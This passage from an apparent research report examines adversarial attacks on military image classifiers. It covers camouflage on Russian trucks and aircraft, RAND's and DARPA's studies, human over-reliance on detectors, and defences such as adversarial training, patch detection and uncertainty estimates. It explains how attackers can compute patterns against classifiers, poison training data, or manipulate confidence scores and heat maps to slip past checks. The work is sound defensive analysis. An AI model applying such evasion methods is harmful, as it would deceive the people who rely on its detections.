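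Published footage can't settle how much striped paint protects trucks, even if all of it is genuine. Suppose trucks make 1,000 journeys, 100 of them in striped trucks, and the paint halves the risk of being hit by a drone from 10% to 5%. Drones then hit 90 plain trucks and 5 striped ones. Now suppose the drone units publish every strike on a striped truck, because people want to see those, but only half of the others. The public sees strikes on 45 plain trucks and 5 striped ones. Striped trucks account for 10% of the published strikes and 10% of the journeys, so the paint appears to do nothing.

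The bias could also run the other way. If commanders give striped trucks a gun escort, the paint will get credit for the escort's successes. If they paint the trucks that use the most dangerous roads, the paint will look less effective than it is. A fair comparison would need the number of painted and plain trucks on the same roads, and a record of what each drone's software had flagged before a person intervened.

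Trucks that the software misses are the hardest to count, because the operator has no reason to save or review the video. Ukrainian developers could find such cases by running old footage through a newer detector or having people watch it. Brave1 told RFE/RL that its side was "continuously adapting" to new camouflage but would not discuss specifics. The statement suggests that the developers take repainting seriously, but they would probably update their software regularly anyway.

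### Tyres on bombers

From about August 2023, Russian crews laid old tyres on the wings and upper bodies of bombers and strike aircraft. A satellite image from 28 August shows them on a Tu-95MS at Engels-2 air base. The publication The War Zone guessed that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles and drones that compare the camera's view with a stored picture of the target.

In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" while discussing AI and its data. She said many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. Newdick treats this as confirmation of The War Zone's guess. Moore's remark is good evidence that tyres can make some models fail, and better than anything public about the trucks, because it comes from an official whose command used such models. But the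 quoted remark is about models in general, and doesn't identify a missile that missed its target or show why Russian crews used the tyres.

The guess and the remark may also concern different technologies. A missile that compares the view below with a stored picture need not use a trained classifier. Tyres placed on a wing could disrupt both image matching and classification by breaking up the wing's straight edges and smooth surfaces, but success against one would not prove success against the other.

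Moore also said, according to Newdick, that programmers could spend a great deal of time teaching a model to handle tyres and gain very little once the enemy tried something else. A crew can move a stack of tyres in an afternoon. The Russians have also painted outlines of aircraft and submarines at their bases, according to RFE/RL, apparently to draw missiles onto empty concrete. These decoys work only if a weapon or its operator identifies a flat drawing as a real target.

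### Computed patterns and guesswork

The Russians probably painted zebra stripes on the supply trucks to fool a model, since it is hard to think of another reason to do so. Whether the trucks count as adversarial examples in the broad sense depends on whether the drones' detectors got them wrong, and that information is not public.

Many researchers use a stricter definition. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) count only AI-based techniques as adversarial attacks. These techniques typically analyse a neural network to calculate the change that will make it fail. Under this definition, stripes that a soldier chose because they looked confusing are ordinary camouflage, even if they work.

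The linear classifier from the theory section shows how much a painter can gain by calculating the pattern from the classifier's weights. In that example, the launcher covers 120 pixels with weights of 0.01, and the paint shifts each pixel by 0.8. If the painter guesses the direction of each shift, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.8 × 0.01 × √120 = 0.09. If the painter calculates the directions from the weights, the effects add up, and the score moves by 0.8 × 0.01 × 120 = 0.96, about eleven times as far.

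Real stripes differ from random dots, however, and bold paint may disrupt both the outlines and the textures that a deep network relies on. In Woo and Lee's altered photographs, a random pattern caused most of the drop in performance that one computed design caused. Patterns chosen by guesswork can therefore impair a detector considerably, especially one trained only on green trucks.

The patterns on the trucks were more likely guessed than computed, because they appeared quickly, varied from one vehicle to another, and resemble a famous scheme designed for human eyes. But their appearance doesn't rule out computation. The Fraunhofer researchers discussed in the theory section computed splinter patterns that look like ordinary military camouflage, and an attacker could in principle restrict a computed pattern to black and white stripes.

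A defender with good photographs of a pattern painted on trucks could test whether it was computed to fool a detector. The defender would add the pattern to pictures of trucks, run the detector on them, and repeat the process with stripes of the same colours and widths in different arrangements. If the original reduces detection far more than the rearranged versions, someone probably computed it. If it reduces detection only slightly more, the result is ambiguous, because a pattern computed on a poor substitute for the detector could perform about as well as a lucky guess. A pattern could also improve without any calculation. If units copy the paint of the trucks that come back, they are running a slow black-box search by trial and error.

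Whether the enemy computed a pattern or found it by luck would affect what the defender does next. A computed pattern suggests that the enemy has a copy of the detector or a good substitute, so the defender should look for a leak and expect a new pattern after retraining. A lucky guess points to a gap in the training pictures. In a coalition, that gap may matter more than a leak, because if several allies trained on the same photographs of green trucks, their detectors could all miss the same striped truck even though the enemy had never studied any of the detectors.

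### RAND's feasibility study

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues at RAND examined whether adversarial attacks would be worth the effort for an enemy. In their scenario, the United States searches for one valuable enemy asset with cameras, synthetic aperture radar and intercepted communications. AI systems screen the data, fusion software combines their detections, and people review whatever the software reports. The enemy wants the asset to go unreported.

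Two limits on the study favour a low estimate of the risk. It left decoys for later work because of limited time and resources and its sponsor's preference. It also assumed that the enemy had to change something physical, on the grounds that an enemy who could alter pixels inside an American network could do more destructive things there, much as Walter's team argued about the boat at Plymouth. That assumption is reasonable if the enemy wants immediate damage, but the study also notes that subtle changes could let an intruder stay in the network unnoticed.

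The first experiment measured how much information about the target model helps an attacker. The team trained a simple network that sorted tiny photographs into ten classes with 73% accuracy, then attacked it with the one-step gradient method.

| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 8% |
| Its training data and design | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
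| Neither | 18% |

Secrecy helped the defender only slightly. When Zhang and colleagues blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different sensor, accuracy under attack rose from 18% to 20%. This result is hard to reconcile with the study's conclusion that such attacks have "high knowledge requirements". Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pictures may have been so uniform that any two models trained on them would be alike, and an enemy would find it harder to build a substitute for a military detector. The attacker in this test could also change every pixel.

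One defence tested was for the owner to split the training data, build several models and keep the spares in case someone steals the one in use. Three models each trained on a third of the data were only 10–12% accurate under attack, compared with 18% for the full model under the same attack. Keeping spares would make sense only for an owner who expected theft.

For cameras, the study appears to draw on the same desert trial with a Jeep that Hartnett's team described. At about 30 metres, printed patterns made two of the detectors report the Jeep as two objects. The effect disappeared as the drone climbed and the patterns shrank in the image. This is a slightly larger effect than Hartnett's team reported, but the patterns did not hide the Jeep.

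From this, Zhang and colleagues conclude that a pattern meant to defeat distant surveillance would have to be at least as large as a football field, too large for a mobile vehicle to carry on its roof or in its camouflage paint. They also argue that even if a pattern worked in 99% of video frames, a camera recording 30 frames a second would detect the vehicle about once every 1 / (30 × 0.01) = 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. This assumes that each frame is an independent chance of detection, but a pattern that works from one side may hide a truck for a whole pass and fail completely on the next.

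The radar experiment resembles the painted trucks more closely. The team simulated a corner reflector, a simple metal shape about 30 centimetres wide that sends radar pulses straight back, and placed one at the centre of each vehicle in a collection of radar images. The team did not tailor the reflectors to the detector, but its average precision still fell from 57% to 32%. Reflectors at random places in the scene had no effect. After the team retrained the detector on vehicles with reflectors, it scored 56%. The experiment was only a simulation, but it quantifies the argument about the trucks, that a crude, unfamiliar change can seriously degrade a detector's performance until its owner has examples to train on.

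Crude methods also worked better than a computed attack in the tests on intercepted speech. A system that identified speakers of Mandarin was right 82% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 70% with a computed change to the recording, 56% with added static, and 32% with a lower sampling rate. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the computed change was designed to defeat transcription software, not speaker identification. The study also cites FAKEBOB, a newer attack designed for speaker recognition. It succeeded 70–100% of the time when played through the air, mostly in quiet laboratory conditions.

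Zhang and colleagues thought fusion would help only if designers did it well. As a warning, they cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software changed her label at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before impact and discarded her past positions each time, so it never worked out where she was going. They doubt that a simple majority vote is good enough, and recommend that fusion software keep tracking an object even while its label changes. In a shared picture, that would mean keeping a contact on the map when two allies disagree about what it is.

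Overall, they judged that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic papers imply, and that an enemy usually has cheaper and more effective alternatives. They made four recommendations:

- assess each system by what an enemy could realistically do to it, what a leak would change and what the attack would cost
- follow new research on attacks and test which of them matter in the field
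- build sturdier models, prepare the inputs better and combine sensors properly
- maintain support teams that can detect an attack and respond quickly

The war has so far supported the judgement about cheaper alternatives. The known Russian measures are paint and old tyres, and nothing public suggests that anyone used computation to design them. The war has given less support to the claim that patterned paint is impractical for a mobile vehicle. Russian crews have painted entire trucks, and the drones that target them come close enough to resolve the pattern, unlike the distant sensors in RAND's scenario. The argument from distance still holds for a satellite that records half a metre per pixel, because narrow stripes would mostly blur into grey.

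Zhang and colleagues also wrote that adversarial attacks were limited to one kind of sensor. This claim was already doubtful when the study appeared, because two teams had published attacks in 2021 that used a single object against both cameras and lidar. Those objects would not necessarily work against radar or radio intercepts, which RAND's scenario relied on.

The decoys that RAND left out have become a large part of the air war. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes cheap Russian drones with a lens that makes them look like armed ones on radar. They reportedly made up half of some attack waves and cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand dollars or more. The effect of these decoys is easier to observe because the defender fires a missile. Maurin, who served in a command post at Pokrovsk and now runs a company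 that develops decoys, proposes aiming such deception at automated classifiers too, but says he has not observed this effect.

### SABER

In March 2025 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a programme to test the question on military vehicles. Unlike RAND, DARPA regards the risk as largely unknown. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), the programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, says that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, with full control of the data and access to the model. It is much less clear how an enemy could combine different attacks to cause real harm in battle.

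SABER uses a standing red team, a group with permission to attack a system to find its weaknesses. The programme lasts 24 months and has four stages, with repeated exercises instead of one final examination. DARPA's *SABER* page gives the targets as autonomous ground and air vehicles that the armed forces could deploy within one to three years. DARPA's answers to bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), list the likely sensors as optical and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, lidar and radar for the ground vehicle, and optical and thermal cameras for the aircraft. The red team has to consider effects on several sensors, so a pattern that defeats one camera may not be enough.

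The attackers may combine physical objects, computed attacks, computer intrusion and electronic warfare. For example, they could put a patch in the vehicle's path or break into a sensor and corrupt its images. They must gain access as well as cause the error, and academic papers often skip the access step. The attack must affect the AI itself, so just disabling the defenders' command computers doesn't count. DARPA also plans to test poisoned training data and to vary how much the attackers know, from white-box access to almost nothing.

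This goes beyond RAND's study, which left out network intrusion. DARPA will also measure how much the red team degrades both the detector's output and the decisions of the person supervising the vehicle. Each exercise lasts at least seven days. The first, about a month into the programme, is mainly to measure normal performance, which provides the baseline that the footage from Ukraine lacks.

The plan leaves out some matters that concern a coalition. DARPA told bidders to assume that the vehicles operate independently, although it might experiment with groups. Its published answers do not describe a picture of the situation shared between nations. The plan also excludes improving the vehicles' defences, although the red team will tell the defenders what it found.

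According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, and more contracts may follow. If the programme's 24 months began around then, it would run into early 2028. Any results so far may remain secret, because participants in the exercises need a Secret clearance and DARPA must approve every publication. In that case, allies would learn of a weakness in a shared system only if the United States chose to tell them.

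### Whether the war has demonstrated an attack

SABER started from the premise that adversarial attacks on AI had "not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". The tyres and Moore's remark about them were already public when DARPA wrote this, so the agency apparently didn't regard them as a demonstration. It may have meant only computed attacks, or wanted evidence that a weapon had failed.

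An army at war has very probably painted its trucks to fool machine vision, so the threat no longer depends on a hypothetical enemy. But nobody has shown publicly that a drone's detector missed a truck because of its paint. Kolesnyk's confidence doesn't prove that the paint failed, either.

The Plymouth sea trial came closer in one respect, because a printed pattern on a real vessel made a detector fail. But the researchers had poisoned the detector themselves and used their own boat.

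Ukraine could probably determine whether the stripes make its detector miss trucks more often. Its developers would only need to take frames in which a person can see a striped truck, run them through the detector used in early June, and compare the miss rate with that for plain trucks at the same distance and in the same light. They may well have done so, but neither side has much reason to publish the result while the striped trucks are still on the road.

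## Studies of people who rely on a classifier that may be fooled

Whether a striped truck gets past a drone can depend on the drone's operator as well as its software. Similarly, errors on a shared map do harm when people act on a wrong label or fail to act because a label is missing.

### What each failure means for a commander

If an adversarial example hides a launcher, the commander may send a convoy down a road within the launcher's range without anyone on the staff knowing there was a decision to make. An adversarial example can also make the classifier report a launcher that isn't there. The commander then has to decide how to respond, and may fire a scarce missile at an empty clearing or hold back an advance that could have gone ahead.

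The damage is harder to repair when the classifier mislabels a civilian bus or an ally's vehicle as a target. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in separate accidents, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to faults in automated tracking and identification, and partly to a habit of leaving the system on its automated settings. In a coalition, such an accident also strains relations with the country whose people died, so an enemy might try to cause one by putting patterns computed to fool the classifier on civilian or captured vehicles.

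Staff can also reject a system that is right. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own judgement instead. In all these cases, people and machines made mistakes together without anyone tampering with the sensors, and an attacker would be trying to cause the same kinds of mistakes.

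### One label in two headquarters

Suppose someone fixes a computed pattern to the roof of a civilian fuel tanker, and country A's detector labels the tanker "missile launcher, 0.83" (the example and its numbers are invented). Given a minute with the image, an analyst in A's headquarters would probably notice the hose reel and the filling station next door. But she has 200 detections to review before her shift ends, and the vehicle is about the right length for a missile launcher, so she clicks "confirm".

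Country C's headquarters receives the label, the position, the time and the word "confirmed". The officer there can't see the hose reel. He can consider whether a launcher is plausible at that position, and he can compare the report with his own radar, which shows a large metal vehicle. Both checks support the label, but neither distinguishes a launcher from a tanker. He also doesn't know whether someone confirmed the label after studying it for a minute or glancing at it for two seconds.

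Two reviews can even catch fewer mistakes than one. Suppose A's analyst, working alone, would catch 80 of 100 such errors and miss 20. If C's officer then catches a tenth of those she missed, 18 get through. But if the analyst works faster because she knows that C will check too, she may catch only 60. The officer then catches 4 of the other 40, and 36 get through.

The attack can also affect people who can see the image themselves, if they have to hurry. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), people saw altered pictures briefly and had to choose between two wrong labels. They leaned towards the attacker's chosen label. The effect was clear when they answered quickly and not statistically significant when they answered slowly.

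The officer in C has a different handicap. He has little knowledge of his own to check the label against. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), an experiment on wrong AI answers that came with explanations, participants who relied on what they already knew rated their trust in wrong answers at 4.47 on average and in right answers at 5.76. Those who relied on a general trust in AI trusted both about equally.

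### Who follows the algorithm

Psychologists call it automation bias when people rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies, and algorithm aversion when they reject one that would have helped. Horowitz and Kahn's study, the largest in a military setting, included 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States.

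Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds in each of ten rounds to look at an aircraft with some features hidden. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and they could keep their answer or change it. The instructions described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, regardless of the description.

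Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Random advice agrees with a person's first answer about half the time, and people have little reason to change an answer the adviser agrees with, so participants probably changed their answer in nearly half of the rounds in which the adviser disagreed.

People who knew a little about AI deferred to the algorithm most. On Horowitz and Kahn's combined scale of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience, the estimated chance of switching answers after the algorithm's advice was 20% at the bottom, 25% around the middle and 16% at the top. Participants who had got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. More difficult pictures raised the switching rate by 3.5 percentage points, while describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised it by less than two.

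Switching was not always a mistake. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to accept advice from a source with a record of testing. The study is therefore better evidence about which people defer than about whether they defer too much.

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took the same test. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

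| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, model estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. The first pair of figures for this understates the risk, though. Judging by the number of rounds, both figures are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was right. The model estimate covers only rounds with wrong advice, so it is closer to what a commander would want to know, but it still includes people whose first answer was already wrong.

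The figures for correct advice have the opposite fault. If only half of the rounds had correct advice, 45% of all rounds would be nearly all of that half, so the count seems to include people who were right from the start and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues take the count as a sign that cadets are as averse to algorithms as everyone else. But they acknowledge that it can't be used to tell distrust from confidence in one's own answer, so it is weak evidence of aversion in either group.

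It is also unclear why the cadets did better. West Point teaches them about AI, but they were also much better at the task itself, and the public had taken the test three years earlier. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, whereas the young civilians made almost no distinction. Giving weight to testing is sensible for ordinary images, but it could help an attacker, because a detector's good record on those images does not predict how it will handle one altered to fool it.

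Neither experiment covers the case of the hidden launcher. Participants always saw an aircraft and answered before any advice arrived. As Kahn and colleagues note, the test therefore could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system raised no alert.

### Image analysts, and a gap in the research

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) tested working analysts on AI-generated images, a different kind of deception from adversarial examples. The 32 US intelligence analysts judged whether 40 pictures of people were real photographs or AI-generated, took a 30-minute course on typical flaws, such as malformed hands and impossible shadows, and then judged another 40. Their accuracy rose from 72% to 81%.

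Most of the gain came from real photographs, on which accuracy rose by about 14 points, though this estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 27.7 points). The rise is encouraging because earlier courses had mostly made people more suspicious of everything. Everyone took the course, so part of the gain may have come from practice on the first 40 pictures.

Skill at spotting generated pictures may not carry over to adversarial examples, because analysts spot a generated picture, which shows something that never happened, by looking for flaws in the image. A photograph of a truck with an adversarial patch on its roof is genuine, so the analyst has to notice that the classifier's label doesn't match the truck.

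None of these studies used adversarial inputs, and there seems to be no public experiment in which military staff or image analysts work with a classifier under attack. Research on human factors is also rare outside the military. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, screened 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025 and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors. Their automatic filter may have missed some, but such papers would still be rare unless it missed a great many.

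### How staff come to distrust a working system

According to *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, trust can drop sharply after a person sees an AI system make one mistake, and people rely on AI less when the stakes are high. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites earlier work in which people came to distrust and underestimate detectors after they failed on images that looked easy. Adversarial examples tend to cause this kind of failure, such as labeling a plainly visible truck a bird, which people excuse less readily than missing a truck in fog.

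Fan and colleagues argue that frequent attacks fail because staff stop using the system, and the attacker can no longer influence their decisions. In their simulations, a few well-timed attacks had more effect than frequent ones, since users who have seen a run of correct answers check less. The simulated users followed programmed rules, so the result shows only what would happen if people behaved that way. It fits a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, in which people made more over-reliance errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

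An enemy who wants allies to abandon a detector would cause obvious errors. Suppose staff find 95 of 100 launchers with the detector and 60 without it. If they switch it off because of five absurd labels, they will miss 35 more launchers, none of which carried an adversarial pattern.

Staff can also ignore part of a system's output for good reasons. *Towards human-agent knowledge fusion (HAKF) in support of distributed coalition teams* (Braines, Cerutti and colleagues, 2020) describes a British nightclub camera connected to a general activity-recognition model, which kept reporting shot put and hammer throw. The system lets users mark those labels as normal for that camera, so that later tools in the pipeline ignore them. But if an attacker could make the model label a real incident "shot put", those tools would ignore it too.

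### Can an explanation expose an attack?

Heat maps, a common form of explanation, colour each part of an image by how much it contributed to the label. If the map for "missile launcher" highlights the trees, something is wrong. The hope is that an attack would show up in the map this way.

In their 2018 paper linking adversarial examples to coalition situational understanding, Tomsett, Widdicombe and colleagues examined heat maps for a classifier of handwritten digits. Attacks changed the maps, but not in a way that reliably revealed the attack. An analyst has only the map for the image that arrived, without the original map that would make a change easy to see, and maps for untouched images vary too.

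Heat maps may be more useful for revealing what a model has learned. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) describes an invented scenario in which an analyst uses a partner's unfamiliar vehicle classifier. The heat map shows that the label is based on the camouflage pattern. The analyst doubts the label, knowing that the enemy paints the same patterns on several types of vehicle. This is a plausible way to catch a mistake, but it depends as much on the analyst's knowledge as on the map.

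Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, asked 160 people to predict which of two labels a classifier had chosen for an image. Some images were unaltered photographs that the classifier confidently gets wrong. For these, the researchers estimated from a fitted model that a typical participant predicted the mistake 26% of the time without help and 49% with heat maps. On images that the classifier got right, heat maps lowered correct predictions from 97% to 95%.

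That small loss could outweigh the gain, because wrong labels are usually rare. If ten of 1,000 labels were wrong and people doubted labels at the rates in the experiment, heat maps would help them catch about two more mistakes but make them doubt about 26 more correct labels. Heat maps might still be worthwhile before a strike, when an unnecessary check does far less harm than hitting the wrong target.

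In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), explanations also reduced the effect of adversarial images on people. But in one example from that study, the classifier labelled an altered picture of a jeep "ambulance", and the explanation highlighted a red cross. An officer who saw that highlight might well find the label more convincing.

Attackers can also target the explanation. Pesce and Wei (2025), in *eXIAA*, altered images so that the explanations changed greatly while the label stayed the same and the images looked almost unchanged. They needed only the model's outputs and explanations, but they altered image files rather than physical objects. An enemy could use such an attack to make a correct label look badly reasoned. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a review of medical AI, describes other attacks that make a heat map highlight a chosen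 region or swap the explanations of two labels.

*Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications* (2023) proposes comparing a model's heat map with a prediction of where people would look. A mismatch might mean that the image was manipulated, but it could also result from a faulty model or an inconspicuous object. The paper leaves open how well analysts detect attacks compared with automatic detectors. The officer in country C may be unable to use this approach, because a heat map reveals much of the image that A has decided not to share.

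### Can stated uncertainty expose an attack?

A confidence score is easier to share than an image. If a detector is well calibrated, about 900 of every 1,000 labels with a confidence of 0.9 are right. If the enemy then paints 200 trucks, and the detector gives each of them a wrong label with a confidence of 0.9, only about 900 of the 1,200 labels are right, or 75%, though the detector hasn't changed. A model's calibration depends on its inputs, and the enemy controls some of them.

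Ordinary classifiers can also be very confident about images unlike anything in their training data. In the linear classifier from the theory section, confidence depends only on the score, so any image that scores +6 gets a confidence of 99.8%, even if the training data contained nothing like it.

Evidential deep learning tries to separate these cases. The network outputs an amount of evidence, zero or more, for each of K labels. If e is the evidence for one label and S is the total evidence plus K, then

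probability of that label = (e + 1) / S

uncertainty = K / S

With two labels, this gives the same kind of curve that MATE uses to store trust in a contributor. The amounts of evidence below are illustrative.

| Image | Evidence for launcher | Evidence for tanker | Probability of launcher | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view of a familiar launcher | 18 | 0 | 95% | 0.10 |
| Familiar shape, half under a net | 9 | 9 | 50% | 0.10 |
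| Vehicle in unknown camouflage | 0.2 | 0 | 55% | 0.91 |

An ordinary confidence score would be almost equally low for a vehicle under a net and one in unknown camouflage. The model has plenty of relevant training data for the netted vehicle, but the image is ambiguous (aleatoric uncertainty), whereas it lacks relevant training data for the new camouflage (epistemic uncertainty). Tomsett and colleagues consider epistemic uncertainty especially important for coalitions, whose models are mostly trained on data from earlier operations. In their scenario, it alerts the analyst to a new camouflage pattern, for which a heat map could be meaningless.

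The formula produces this behaviour only if the network has learned to assign little evidence to unfamiliar images. One version of the method generates artificial examples to train the network to do this. The formula also doesn't stop an attacker from finding a change that raises the evidence for "tanker" to 18.

Experiments disagree on whether a classifier's uncertainty rises under attack. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) ran a landmine classifier repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off, and measured its uncertainty by the spread of its answers. Gradient attacks made the classifier give wrong labels, but its uncertainty rose markedly, which would have alerted an operator. These were standard attacks, designed only to change the label and not to keep uncertainty low.

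The opposite happened to CLIP, a widely used model that matches images to text. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tested three strong attacks that could change each pixel by at most one brightness step. On most of 16 image collections, the attacks lowered both the model's accuracy and its uncertainty, so a rule that sent uncertain cases to a person would have missed many of the wrong answers. Retraining the model with a method designed for this problem restored much of the lost uncertainty.

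An attacker who knows that high uncertainty serves as a warning can manipulate the uncertainty directly. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) attacked a network that was trained on handwritten digits and estimated its own uncertainty. This uncertainty was normally lower on digits than on images of letters, which were unfamiliar to the network. Attacks could raise it on the digits or, with more difficulty, lower it on the letters. When the researchers kept only the least uncertain answers, the attacks sharply reduced accuracy at every cut-off.

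An enemy could also benefit from raising uncertainty, since this could flood the analysts with harmless images to review. Prediction sets, another safeguard, have the same two weaknesses. Instead of one label, the model gives a list that should include the right one in, say, 90% of cases, provided that new images resemble those used to set it up. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) explains that attacks can break this condition, so that the list leaves out the right label or grows too long to be useful.

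Consistent with these results, *GraphRectify* (2026), a study of software that screens inputs for adversarial examples, notes that attackers who take such software into account can often bypass it, even when it looked reliable in earlier tests. Low uncertainty is therefore weak evidence that an input is safe, though high uncertainty is still a good reason to check it again.

In a coalition, the uncertainty may also come from a partner's model. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) shows that a model's supplier can make it report false uncertainty for chosen inputs while still labelling them correctly. A supplier could use this to make an ally hesitate over one type of vehicle, and an ordinary accuracy test would not detect the manipulation.

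Some evidence suggests that people make good use of accurate uncertainty estimates. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* describes an experiment with a self-driving car in which participants who could see the system's uncertainty spent more time on other tasks, yet took over faster when they had to. But Tomsett and colleagues cite a survey that found no systematic studies of how epistemic uncertainty affects decisions. They add that people reason badly with probabilities and somewhat better with frequencies, so "wrong in about 3 of 10 cases like this" may help an officer more than a confidence score of "0.71".

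## What coalition partners can do, and how well each measure is supported

An accurate error rate helps an officer decide how far to trust a label, but it does not make the classifier harder to fool. Partners can also harden the classifier, use other sources to catch its mistakes, and limit what anyone does based on a single report. The evidence is strongest for hardening, which one laboratory can test by itself, and weakest for measures that need several nations to cooperate.

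### Hardening the model

Alhajjar (2022) recommended adversarial training in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an essay for NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre. Results for detectors since then have been discouraging. Bayer found that repeated rounds of adversarial training gave little protection against new patches. Small training sets make the results worse. *ARMOR* reports unstable training and poor results in every test when the method was used on an aerial car detector with fewer than 1,000 training images.

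A simpler method worked better. It reuses the boxes people have already drawn around the cars. After ordinary retraining, it blacks out everything outside the boxes and puts a patch of random pixels on each car, so the model has to rely on the car itself and learns to handle cars that are partly covered. A model trained only this way reports many objects that aren't there in normal pictures, so the last phase of training mixes the unmasked images back in.

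The table shows the detector's average confidence that a car is present on the street in Du's study. A confidence of 0.5 or above normally counts as a detection.

| Detector | No patch | Patch made without knowing the defence | Patch made against the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not retrained | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Ordinary retraining | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Compression, patch removal or smoothing | 0.91–0.96 | 0.31–0.48 | 0.14–0.30 |
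| *ARMOR* | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

An average of 0.62 still leaves some cars undetected. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.20, so if they followed a bell curve, about 27% of the cars would score below 0.5. The best of several attacks designed to beat the defence lowered the average to 0.48. Against printed patches, which were made without knowledge of the defence, the hardened detector averaged 0.75 and the ordinarily retrained one averaged 0.38.

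The method needs no extra labels, but it may make the detector worse in conditions the training images don't show. When fast-moving toy cars without patches were blurred by motion, the hardened detector scored 0.65 and the ordinary one scored 0.95. The main tests also cover only one street and one kind of vehicle. The results are good evidence that a nation with few images can make a patch attack harder, but weak evidence about other places and vehicles, such as trucks in a wood.

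Input filtering is meant to remove the adversarial pattern before the image reaches the detector. In the Plymouth tests, compression did well against altered pixels. It did poorly against printed patches, because attackers make them smooth enough to survive a blurry camera. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes computed fog that fooled other models 84% of the time when added to overhead images, and survived compression and filtering. The result shows that an attacker can put the harmful pattern in the coarse detail that filters preserve, although nobody can arrange real fog that precisely.

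Partners can also try to find the patch and blank it out. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared nine such methods on patches that hid people from 11 detectors. Average precision was 31 out of 100 with no defence and about 76 with each of the best three. One of these, PAD, also remained effective against attackers who knew how it worked, but it took about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video. Attackers could easily get round some of the others. Most methods also did little against patches that looked like natural pictures, although those patches were less effective even with no defence.

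Success on pictures of people may not carry over to aerial images. In the *ARMOR* tests, PAD left the cars at 0.48 even against an attacker who didn't know about it. Construction sites and other clutter may have made the patches harder to pick out. *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025) instead trains a single detector, partly on drone images, to find both patches and the objects under them. In simulated flights, this reduced the success of attacks that adapted to it. *Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026) still lists robustness as an open problem for overhead images generally.

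### What certified defences add

Some certified defences refuse suspicious images instead of certifying their labels. The method in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) is guaranteed to refuse every adversarial example whose total change stays below a set size, but it also refuses some unaltered images. If it refused 5% of those, then among 10,000 images including ten adversarial examples within that limit, it would refuse all ten and about 500 unaltered images. The paper contrasts this with an older method that is guaranteed to flag only adversarial examples but misses some of them.

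A coalition might want both, because missing an altered image is the worse mistake before a strike, while a false alarm is worse before the coalition accuses a partner of sending tampered data.

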